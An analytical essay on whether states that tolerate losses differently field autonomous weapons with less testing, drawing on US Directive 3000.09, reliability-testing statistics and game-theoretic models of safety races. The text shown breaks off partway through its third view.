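# Whether unequal tolerance for losses leads states to field autonomous weapons with less testing

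## Losses, testing and what the question asks

An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets with no further action by a human operator. Simple versions have existed for decades, such as guns that defend ships and bases by firing at incoming missiles faster than a crew could react. Newer versions use machine learning and can travel towards the enemy and search for targets. Governments want autonomous weapons largely because they can do dangerous work in place of soldiers. The weapons also fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The usual remedy is testing, but testing takes time, and soldiers continue to do the dangerous work meanwhile.

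States differ in how many deaths their publics and leaders will accept. The question is whether that difference changes how much testing a state demands before it fields autonomous weapons, and whether a careful state can keep its rules when a rival is less careful. Fielding here means putting a weapon into operational use, which includes taking a prototype into battle.

### Four kinds of loss

"Tolerance for losses" sounds like a single quantity. It covers at least four, and they don't all push the same way.

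Most discussion is about soldiers whom the enemy kills. Casualty sensitivity is the term for how far deaths among a country's own soldiers reduce support for a war or for its leaders. A state that is very sensitive to these deaths has a reason to field autonomous weapons early, since each month of trials is a month in which people hold positions that machines might have held. (This assumes the machine works well enough to replace anyone. A drone that misses its targets half the time may leave the infantry where they were.)

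Soldiers can also die because their own side's weapon malfunctions. It may mistake them for the enemy, or a defensive gun may fail to fire at an incoming rocket that then kills them. A state averse to such deaths has a reason to test for longer.

Civilian deaths also give a state reason to test, if it minds them, which may depend on whose civilians they are. Even a government that cared little about foreign civilians would have military reasons to avoid killing them. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, made this argument in a June 2026 letter to the US defense secretary, which DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes at length. Gallego warned that hastily fielded weapons could cause friendly fire and kill civilians in host countries, and that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights after any such incident.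 An adversary who understood this might manipulate the weapon to provoke one.

Militaries also accept losses of machines. Military buyers call a machine "attritable" when it is cheap enough that they expect to lose it in use and accept the loss. Defense Daily's *Hegseth Directs Widespread Use Of Expendable Drones By End Of 2026* describes an American order to buy small drones on roughly this basis. If a failure destroys only a cheap airframe, it can make sense to skip some of the trials and learn from the losses. But the same drone may carry a warhead, and a software error that sends it into an empty field could also send it into a friendly trench.

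Loss tolerance has to be defined as tolerance for a particular kind of loss in return for a particular gain. A government might accept thousands of infantry deaths and still refuse a weapon that sometimes attacks its own side. Another might dread both, and we could not predict from its general aversion to losses whether it would field the weapon early or test it for longer.

### Where autonomy begins

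The most widely cited definition comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Under its definition, an autonomous weapon system can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator" after someone has switched it on. The definition also covers "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator watches and can stop from attacking. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find and rank the candidates, time the shot and steer the missile. An uncrewed system has nobody aboard but isn't necessarily autonomous, since a pilot may be flying it by remote control the whole time.

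American policy does not require a human to approve each strike, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz counts the common belief that it does among the myths about autonomous weapons (*Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

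The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* observes that many existing weapons fit more than one of the Pentagon's definitions depending on their operating mode, such as a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should cover the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. These ambiguities make it harder to compare states. Under the American rules, the most senior review depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, so two armies with identical drones could classify them differently and have to review them to different degrees.

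### Why learned software is hard to test

Engineers check a weapon through verification, which means checking whether the system meets its specification, and validation, which means checking whether the specification fits the job. Suppose an army orders a drone that recognises tanks in clear daylight. If the drone does so, it passes verification, but it fails validation if the tanks it will meet are under netting in fog. Engineers carry out developmental testing first. Operational testing comes late in the process, normally before full fielding, when ordinary troops use the weapon under realistic combat conditions.

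Conventional weapons are also tested, and nobody can test them in every setting, but software that learns from data is harder to test. In ordinary software, a programmer writes rules that another programmer can read. A learned system gets its behaviour from adjusting a very large number of internal values until its outputs fit a set of examples. Inspecting those values does not generally reveal what the system will do with a scene unlike the examples. The paper *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* calls such systems brittle, because they can stop working outside the circumstances they were built for, and opaque, because they may be unable to explain an output in terms an operator understands. Operators may not notice when a system is outside those circumstances. The paper describes the range of scenarios that testers would need to cover as "immense, if not infinite".

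The enemy makes this worse by looking for the paint scheme, decoy or radio signal that makes a weapon fail, and then using it everywhere. Civilian products don't face conditions chosen to defeat them. Drones that run the same software share the same weakness, so many can fail at once even if their average failure rate on the test range was low.

Software updates also complicate testing. Retraining the software is the obvious response to a new decoy, but it can change behaviour unrelated to the decoy, and earlier tests covered only the old version. The directive requires testers to confirm that engineers can reprogram a weapon's algorithms quickly, but it also requires new tests after changes to check that critical safety features still work.

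Testing is still useful, and a state has options between finishing every trial and skipping them all. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* recommends designing systems to fail harmlessly and fielding them in stages. The military certifies a few functions, lets troops use those, and keeps testing the riskier ones. Two states might therefore do the same total amount of testing and differ only in how much of it they finish before the weapon first fires at anyone.

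### How many trials a claim of reliability needs

Suppose each use of a weapon either goes right or fails, with the same unknown probability of failure *p* every time, and suppose that no trial affects another. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a weapon with failure rate *p* would rarely manage such a run, then a clean run is evidence that the true rate is lower. To show a rate below *p* with confidence *C*, the tester needs (1 − *p*)^*n* to be no larger than 1 − *C*, and taking logarithms gives

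*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

Quality engineers know this as the success run theorem. Jose (2023) states it in terms of reliability, which is 1 − *p*. In one of the paper's small examples, 22 trials without a failure support a claim of 90% reliability at 90% confidence. The number of trials needed grows quickly as the claim gets stronger.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials at 90% confidence | Clean trials at 95% confidence |
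|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

At 95% confidence, showing that a failure rate is below *p* takes approximately 3 divided by *p* trials without a failure. The documentation of *reliability*, a software library for engineers, also gives the figure of 2,995 trials for a 0.1% claim, with the warning that any failure during the test defeats the claim. A tester who wants to allow for one failure needs 473 trials for the 1% claim instead of 299.

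A weapon that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. A weapon that fails only 0.1% of the time will still fail at least once in 299 trials about a quarter of the time, and the army will then delay a weapon it should have wanted. If the army instead stops after 50 trials without a failure, it can rule out only failure rates above roughly 6%.

The row of the table that a state needs depends on the kind of loss a failure causes. If a failed drone falls out of the sky, a 10% failure rate may be fine. If a failed drone attacks the platoon that launched it, even 0.1% could be too high for an army that launches ten thousand a month, because that would mean ten such attacks a month. A state's tolerance for losses therefore sets the failure rate it is willing to leave possible, and how sure it wants to be that the true rate is no higher.

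For learned software, the formula's numbers are best read as a minimum. They hold only if the trials resemble combat, and 2,995 failure-free flights over a desert range are weak evidence about a forest in winter with an enemy jamming the signal. Repeating one scenario three hundred times gives far less information than running three hundred different ones. Simulation can supply many trials quickly, but only under conditions its designers thought to include. If an update changes how the weapon behaves, the trials have to be repeated, or at least those the change affects.

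### An example of a demanding rule

Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012. This paragraph describes the January 2023 version, which a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite. It requires rigorous verification and validation, and realistic developmental and operational testing, for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it covers, however the weapon was purchased. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an adaptive enemy; that it completes attacks within the time and area its commanders intended, or else stops or gets further input from the operator; and that it is robust enough to limit the chance and consequences of failure. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding. At the second review, the officials verify, among other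 things, that testing assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behaviour, that operators have adequate training, that someone is monitoring changes in how and where it is used, and that lawyers have completed a review. A weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

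It is harder to judge how demanding this is in practice. The directive specifies no failure rate or number of trials. It defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and leaves officials to decide what is acceptable. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security notes that the 2012 version said testing would "ensure" these results and that the newer wording is softer (Scharre (2023)). Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023) thought the revision made the review process clearer without adding major new limits. The Pentagon has also disclosed little about which weapons have gone through review, as DefenseScoop reports, so compliance is much harder for outsiders to check than the rule itself.

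Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attack are exempt from the senior reviews, so long as they fire at objects and not at people. The exemption removes only these extra approvals, and the testing requirements still apply. It may partly reflect a state relaxing its procedures where its own soldiers' lives are at stake. But shooting down a rocket also endangers fewer bystanders than searching for targets on the ground, and a parallel exemption covers the defence of vehicles with nobody in them.

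### Three answers

One answer is that states which tolerate losses will field weapons before testing is complete, and that more careful rivals will lower their own standards for fear of falling behind. The opposite answer is that states least able to tolerate losing soldiers gain the most from sending machines instead, so they have more reason to hurry. A third is that attitudes to casualties explain little, and that the amount of testing depends mainly on how threatened a state feels, how useful the weapon is, and whether anyone outside the program can hold it back.

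## The view that loss-tolerant states pull the others down

If careful states cut their trials short for fear of falling behind, the least careful of the serious competitors determines how much testing everyone does.

### Scharre and Danzig

Paul Scharre has made the best-known version of this argument about military AI. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre warns that a military that wants to field AI before its competitors may accept risks it would otherwise refuse, and that its competitors may do the same in response. Scharre calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety, but denies that there is an arms race in the usual sense, which implies abnormal growth in military spending. One outside estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. Because the mere belief in a race is enough to make militaries cut corners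 on safety, Scharre therefore asks governments to stop making claims about an AI arms race. *Mutually Automated Destruction* (2026), CSET's notice of a *New York Times* article, still describes an accelerating global race to build autonomous weapons.

Scharre thinks militaries want weapons they can trust, and they often buy equipment that is sturdier than the commercial equivalent. But they are also used to accidents. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents outside war between 2006 and 2020, and accidents of all kinds accounted for nearly 32% of deaths in the forces. An organisation that regards such deaths as a normal part of its work may well accept an unreliable weapon that it thinks is valuable.

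Scharre considers it "undoubtedly true" that Russia and China care less about safety than the United States does, and quotes the US National Security Commission on AI, which thought both countries likely to field AI systems after less rigorous testing. The commission was forecasting the behavior of its own country's rivals, and Scharre gives no figures for how much either country tests.

The article's most detailed example of a shortcut is the American V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors that crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash in April 2000, killing 19 people. Evidently, even a country with an elaborate testing system can skip most of an important set of tests. But the program's manager blamed a funding deadline, and the account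 doesn't mention a foreign competitor. So although the Osprey is good evidence that hurry leads to skipped tests, it is hardly any evidence that rivals cause the hurry.

In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig accepted the reasons for seeking technological superiority but denied that it amounts to security, because superior weapons may deter attacks but can't deter accidents. New technologies also spread quickly, often to states whose safety standards are likely to be lower and less well funded. If one of those states loses control of a pathogen, a computer virus or an AI system, the damage may reach the United States. Danzig therefore wanted Washington to help its opponents keep control of their systems through agreed reporting, common contingency plans and treaties.

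Danzig and Scharre describe different harms. In Danzig's argument, a loss-tolerant state harms a careful one directly, through accidents that cross borders, even if the careful state never changes its rules. In Scharre's, the harm comes from the careful state's own response and falls on the racers themselves. An excerpt from his essay at CNAS (2019) warns that countries that try to win the race risk endangering themselves as much as their opponents. Danzig also objects to delay, and in a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he complained that the Pentagon needed to "get out of bed" on AI. The race argument is largely about governments that fear both accidents and delay.

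### A race in which the laggard sets the standard

Neither argument explains why a careful state wouldn't let a reckless one go first. Explaining this requires a model of the choice, and most later models build on the one Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They designed it for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but thought it could apply to other technology races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

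In this model, two states each have some level of capability and choose a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A state's score is its capability minus its safety, so more caution slows it down. The state with the higher score fields its weapon first, and only that weapon matters. It works safely with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster for both sides. For each state, winning safely is worth 1, a safe win by its rival is worth 1 − *e*, and a disaster is worth 0. Here *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 a state doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Both states know that the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by *D*.

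Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the laggard has to lower its own safety to just under *s* − *D*, and overtaking is then worth about *s* − *D*, its chance of winning without a disaster. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference between the two is *es* − *D*, so the laggard stays behind as long as

*s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible while still winning, so in the safest equilibrium (the safest pair of choices that neither side would change alone) it sets its safety at the smaller of 1 and *D*/*e*. Less safe equilibria exist, down to *s* = *D*, but they depend on the laggard being ready to take a risk it would regret if it won. With a lead (*D*) of 0.2 and enmity (*e*) of 0.5, safety (*s*) is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

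Armstrong and his co-authors gave every team the same view of disaster, so their paper doesn't deal with unequal tolerance. Adding it takes one step, which is not in their paper. Let a disaster cost the laggard a further *d*, beyond the loss of the prize. By overtaking, the laggard raises the probability of disaster by *D*, so overtaking now costs it an extra *dD*. The advantage of overtaking falls to *es* − *D* − *dD*, and the laggard stays behind as long as

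*s* ≤ (1 + *d*)*D*/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2, the safest equilibrium looks like this:

| Laggard's extra loss from a disaster (*d*) | Leader's safety at *e* = 0.5 | Leader's safety at *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

If the laggard's extra loss rises from 0 to 1, safety doubles and, at the lower enmity, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. The formula does not include the leader's own aversion to disaster because, however strong it is, any safety beyond the limit would let a rival with a more dangerous weapon win the race. The leader's level of safety therefore depends on the rival's tolerance for losses, as the pull-down view requires.

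The calculation also implies that a loss-tolerant state pulls its rival down only if it is behind and the rival's lead is short. A tolerant state that is ahead of a cautious rival is under no pressure, and even a tolerant leader would rather win without a disaster. At *e* = 0.5 and *d* = 0, a lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety, so a careful state that is far enough ahead can keep its rules whatever its rival is like. Nobody has measured a military lead or enmity in these units, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

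### Careful players who don't simply follow

In the race above, the higher score always wins, so a state that is slightly too careful loses everything. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a less extreme contest, in which players buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A player's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. After a disaster, nobody gets the prize, and each player *i* also suffers its own loss *dᵢ*. A player's own aversion to disaster matters again in this contest, because the player can give up a little of its chance of winning for a little more safety.

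An appendix considers a case in which a disaster costs one player twice as much as the other. The researchers ask which player an outsider should help with cheaper computing power, if the outsider cares only about avoiding a disaster. Under many of the settings they tried, a disaster was less likely if the help went to the less careful player. Helping the careful player puts pressure on the other, who responds by cutting back on safety, often by more than the careful player can make up for. Helping the less careful player eases that pressure, while the careful player "will not sacrifice as much on safety in order to compete". The result reverses in other settings, including some where safety is easy to produce and higher performance makes it much harder to achieve. The researchers solved the model numerically at selected points, so they have not proved that these patterns hold generally.

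This only partly supports the view that loss-tolerant states pull the others down. The tolerant player reacts most strongly to competition, and its reaction can raise the danger for everyone. But the careful player gives up less caution than it would in the simple race. An ally that shares technology with the more careful side to make the contest safer could instead make it more dangerous.

In the two models so far, states choose once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a working paper about international races, models states that can also wait. Knowledge grows over time, and a state that knows more can reach the same performance more safely. Each period, a state deploys the most capable version it can build, a less capable version that it understands better, or nothing. The payoff is 0 for winning and −*e* for losing, and a disaster gives both sides −1.

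The laggard deploys early when enmity (*e*) is high and its cruder technology has a decent chance of working. Roughly, *e* multiplied by that chance must exceed a threshold, because the laggard is gambling to avoid a loss of *e* and succeeds only if the weapon works. It gives up if its technology is hopeless, and waits if it doesn't much mind losing. The danger comes from a capable but frustrated laggard, and the leader may then hurry as well, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

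This model doesn't include casualties, but it reflects tolerance for disaster indirectly, through the enmity parameter *e*. Because the harm from a disaster is fixed at 1, *e* measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster. A state that minded disasters half as much would therefore act like a state with twice the enmity. The same is true of the extended race above, where behavior depends on *e*/(1 + *d*). Stafford and his co-authors give both states the same *e*, so applying their result to one tolerant state and one careful one is an extrapolation, though it seems a mild one.

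In the simpler race model, a longer lead always makes the leader safer, but in this model, if enmity is high, the danger can fall when the laggard catches up, because the laggard then has a safer way to compete. Someone worried about a reckless state that is slightly behind could therefore use the simpler model to justify holding it back and this one to justify letting it draw level.

### Would a worse disaster restrain anyone?

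If states raced less when failure would be more terrible, the downward pull from loss-tolerant states would matter most for moderately dangerous weapons. Models give different results on whether states would race less. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that a catastrophe that would hit every player equally does not deter states once a race is under way. A state that waits doesn't escape the catastrophe, because its rival may cause it anyway. The loss therefore counts equally against racing and waiting, and cancels out however large it is. Tan's main subject is artificial general intelligence, but the paper lists autonomous weapons among the other plausible cases.

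In the extended race above, *d* did not cancel, because the laggard made disaster more likely by overtaking. So the disagreement is about whether a state's own haste makes a disaster more likely or only changes which state causes it. For most weapons, haste surely adds some risk. If two armies field unreliable drones, each has its own failures, and the second army could prevent some of them by holding back.

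Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, use a model that allows for restraint. They model two profit-seeking firms, although they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, up to a top speed of 1, while a safety threshold advances at a fixed slower speed *g*. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress at rate *α* and fall with its rival's progress at rate *β*.

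The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a number for how dangerous it is to race from the threshold onwards. If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown in which each responds only to the current state of play. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, perpetual racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead gains by slowing to the threshold for a while, even against a rival that never slows down. The safe interval is worth more than the ground it gives up. Between the two values, the firms can sustain either racing or a joint slowdown. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

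States must therefore race when the risk is low, but they won't race forever when it is high. Stafford and his co-authors report something similar. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most capable version if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever does. A state that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore leave everyone in more danger, because both sides would start using a weapon they had left alone. A partly tested autonomous weapon may be in this position, since it has passed enough trials to look usable but not enough to rule out a serious failure.

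Fudenberg and Koh note that the firms in their model care only about lost profits, and that restraint would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to society. Loss-tolerant states disregard part of the harm, so by the same logic they should behave as if the hazard were lower, which pushes them towards racing. But these firms have identical stakes, so the model can be applied to two tolerant states or two careful ones, and not directly to one of each.

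### What each side knows

A careful state can match its standards to its rival's only if it has some idea what the rival is doing. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, enmity of 0.5, and each team's capability equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4, their formulas give a 60% chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, including its own. The chance is 82% if each team knows only its own capability, and 73% if everyone knows everything. In the last case, the risk is higher than with no knowledge because a leader who sees a rival close behind drops its precautions. More competitors also raise the risk when capabilities are public, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 87%.

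Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later reached almost the opposite conclusion in a study of international technology races. As Jensen and colleagues summarise it, revealing capabilities reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. This exception explains much of the disagreement, because in the Armstrong race a team that cuts enough corners is certain to win. Real weapons programs offer no such guarantee, since a state that skips its trials may field a weapon first and still find that it doesn't work.

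Knowing a rival's conduct is different from knowing its capability, and recent work clearly favours openness about conduct. In an extension of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each side's progress stays hidden from its rival for a fixed time. Over the middle range of risk, the two sides can keep up a slow pace only if that delay is short, because a long delay lets one side cheat and build a large lead before the other reacts. This is a problem for autonomous weapons, because observers can count drones at a parade but can't see how many trials the software went through. Even the Pentagon discloses little about its own reviews.

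*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each stop developing a dangerous technology if the other did, but that suspect each other of being a type that never stops. When the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if neither firm is of that type. With intermediate trust, immediate stopping and a race to disaster can both be equilibria. A state whose rivals wrongly believe it is indifferent to disaster could therefore lead them to race as effectively as one that really is indifferent. This fits Scharre's point that a perceived race is enough, and it means that careless claims about how little an adversary values safety can make a race more likely.

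### A race in the laboratory

There is very little experimental evidence on this. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. The analysis included 338 participants from 172 pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. There were at least five rounds, after which each additional round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money. But players who won or tied could suffer a setback that cost them their earnings and did not hurt the rival. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

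The two researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as players facing 60%. A separate gambling task measured each player's appetite for risk, but the results did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

The result in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. Among players who were level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.61, *p* = 0.002). The effect of race position is weaker. Where both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (−0.296, *p* = 0.048), so players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. That estimate is barely significant, and it is no longer significant when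 the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round (−0.238, *p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates imply that being ahead did not lower the odds of another Unsafe choice.

I would put more weight on the opponent effect than on the paper's title. The effect suggests that unsafe conduct spreads from one competitor to another, as Scharre fears, even where each player bears the losses from their own accidents. The researchers caution that these are associations, since each choice also reflects the whole history of play. The result on risk-taking fits the pull-down view less well, because that view says the tolerant players start the decline in safety, and a person's taste for risk made no detectable difference here. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much safer they would have been without one.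 The participants were individuals playing for small sums, without the generals, voters or test ranges that states have.

### Whose accident is it?

Most of these models have two features that fit autonomous weapons badly. The first is that they have a single prize. In several of them the race ends when somebody wins, and Tan assumes that the second mover gets almost nothing. But an army that fields an attack drone six months after its rival still has the drone, and six months at a disadvantage may be tolerable in peacetime. In the Armstrong race this means a low *e*, and at *e* = 0.2 a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety. During a war, an army can lose territory and lives in those six months, and *e* is much higher. Scharre also expects the pressure on safety to be worst in wartime.

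The view also assumes that the disaster is shared. When an autonomous weapon fails, though, the first victim is often the side that fielded it. Militaries have tolerated very large losses of this kind. Stafford et al. cite Danzig's figure of more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, when the military was rapidly modernising its aircraft.

Whether costs are private or shared changes what a careful leader should do, and the earlier numbers show why. The lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and the laggard has no extra loss from a disaster, so the leader can be no safer than 0.4. Now suppose that a disaster would cost the leader an extra 1. By fielding first it can expect 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If it holds back, and the laggard fields at a safety of 0.2, the result depends on who suffers from a failure:

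- If both sides suffer, holding back is worth 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.7. The leader fields first, at a level of safety it hates.
- If only the side that fielded the weapon suffers, holding back is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, even if the leader gains nothing from its rival's failure. The leader does better to wait.

When the harm from an accident falls only on the state that deploys the weapon, the leader's own aversion to losses matters again, and loss-tolerant states pull the others down much less. A careful state can let a reckless one go first and bear the harm from its own accidents. In Tan's analysis, likewise, making the deploying state alone bear the harm from a catastrophe restores the deterrence that is missing when the harm is shared.

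A race can be unsafe even when a disaster hurts only the state that deployed, a case Stafford and colleagues work through in a version of their model. States have one less reason to rush, since they no longer need to pre-empt a rival's blunder. But the reward for winning remains, and a state frustrated at being behind still gambles. Competition can still leave both sides worse off than if they could have promised each other to be careful.

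Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, likewise assume that a disaster harms only the risk-takers. Their players copy whatever strategy is working for others. In a short race for a large prize, if unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, unsafe play spreads when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, even though everyone would be better off playing safe. Above that range, disasters are frequent enough that safe play prevails without regulation. The same group found that unsafe play spreads much less when some players have far more connections than others. Such unequal networks are arguably closer to how states compete than a contest of equals.

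Defenders of this view can reasonably reply that the worst failures also harm other states. A weapon that attacks the wrong ship or crosses the wrong border can start a fight that neither government wanted. Scharre warns that accidents could undermine international stability in some settings, and the US commission wanted Washington to tell Russia and China that unsafe systems could cause inadvertent escalation. Stafford and his co-authors give the example of software that misinterprets intelligence as evidence of a coming attack and recommends striking first. If such a failure led to a war between nuclear powers, the harm would spread far beyond the state that fielded the software.

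The strength of this reply depends on the weapon. It is strong for armed drones that patrol close to a rival's ships in a crisis, and for anything connected to nuclear forces. It is weaker for a short-range attack drone in a war that has already begun, where a malfunction will usually kill the owner's soldiers or nearby civilians and have little effect on relations between the two governments. Many of the autonomous weapons that armies want in large numbers are of this second kind. With these, a state that keeps testing while its rival rushes doesn't have to suffer the consequences of its rival's accidents, though it may lose ground for a time and may lose soldiers whom the weapon could have replaced. None of these models includes the soldiers lost by waiting.

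The reply also changes which kind of tolerance matters. In the race models, *d* is the harm from a disaster that hits both sides, and a government's willingness to lose infantry is weak evidence of how bad it thinks such a disaster would be. Leaders who accept thousands of deaths at the front may still be terrified of a nuclear exchange, and they would count as careful players in a race where the main danger was escalation.

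## The view that loss-averse states have more reason to hurry

The race argument can reverse if we count the soldiers who die while a weapon is still being tested. Delay does far more harm to a government that could fall over ten deaths a month than to one that ignores them. If so, the states most likely to field partly tested weapons include the rich democracies that the race argument usually treats as careful.

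This argument draws on research that is mostly about when and how democracies go to war. Such research covers little about testing, so applying it to trial periods requires some care.

### Why drones appeal to democracies

Sauer and Schörnig (2012), in *Killer drones*, found that 24 of the 34 countries then listed as owning medium or heavy drones were democracies. They partly accept the explanation that democracies tend to be rich, but point out that even the United States has to choose what to buy. In 2004 the US Army gave up the Comanche, a fast and stealthy helicopter, and turned to slower, technically inferior drones. But their count includes no comparison with the share of democracies among all countries that could afford drones, so it can't separate the effect of wealth from that of politics.

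Sauer and Schörnig's own explanation is that drones seem to offer elected leaders low costs, few dead soldiers and strikes precise enough to respect the laws of war. They consider the reduction in soldiers' deaths the most important attraction. Rising deaths erode support for a war, though how strongly is a question for opinion research. This is especially so in a "war of choice", such as a humanitarian intervention, where national survival isn't at stake. A government can then fall into what Schörnig calls a casualty trap, in which it halts operations to avoid further deaths and so never completes the mission. It can hire contractors or combine air power with local troops, but both have had mixed results. Sauer and Schörnig think governments prefer to replace soldiers with technology.

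They also claim directly that NATO states, to protect troops already in the field, used drones that were not mature enough "by former standards" and lost many of them to malfunctions. This is what the hurry view predicts. But they give no figures and no comparison with states that care less about casualties, and the losses they mention here are of machines, the kind any government finds easiest to accept. Elsewhere they suggest that "hastily fielded" drones killed more civilians along the Afghan–Pakistani border than the drones' supporters had hoped, although estimates of those deaths differ wildly.

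This account applies less clearly to autonomous weapons. The pilot of a large remotely controlled drone may already be on another continent, so handing the pilot's decisions to software saves no pilot's life. Autonomy can still spare soldiers where a remotely controlled machine couldn't replace them, for instance where the enemy jams radio links. It might also reduce the need for staff, since a single Predator or Reaper could require up to 170 people to launch, fly and repair it and handle its images. But Sauer and Schörnig attribute the trend towards autonomy mainly to speed. As fighting gets faster, an army that waits for human decisions falls behind, so even a government that doesn't care about casualties has a reason to hurry.

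### Equipment in place of soldiers

The idea that some states replace soldiers with equipment is older than armed drones. In *Blood and robots* (2019), the political scientist Erik Gartzke treats an army roughly as an economist treats a factory. In his account, a state produces security from labour and capital, and the best mixture depends on their prices and the available technology. Tanks, artillery and aircraft have long replaced some soldiers, but they couldn't replace all of them because combat required human judgement on the spot, and whoever supplied it was in danger. Remote control and automation reduce the need for people to be there. The saving is greatest where "machines are cheap and human lives are considered expensive".

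In *Democratic Militarism*, Jonathan Caverley offers a theory of why voters would want this. He argues that the average voter finds military force more attractive when few soldiers die and richer taxpayers cover most of the bill. An equipment-heavy army allows both. The result is moral hazard, meaning people take more risks when others bear the consequences. One of Caverley's examples is the French war in Algeria. Between 1955 and 1957, France increased its troops there two and a half times but its spending nearly eightfold. It sent conscripts but kept most of them away from the fighting, and local recruits made up 90% of the units that had to pacify the countryside.

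Armies that rely on firepower tend to do badly against insurgents, yet democracies keep using them. An earlier article, *The Myth of Military Myopia* (Caverley 2009), makes the claim most relevant to testing, which is that voters accept a lower chance of winning because fighting this way costs them less. Caverley thinks this explains American strategy in Vietnam under President Johnson better than the usual account of a military that resisted change. Voters who accept an often unsuccessful strategy because it spares soldiers may accept an unreliable weapon for the same reason. But this is an extrapolation, because strategies and weapons fail in different ways. Voters may not blame anyone in particular for a stalemate, but if a robot shoots a platoon, they can blame its manufacturer and the official who approved it.

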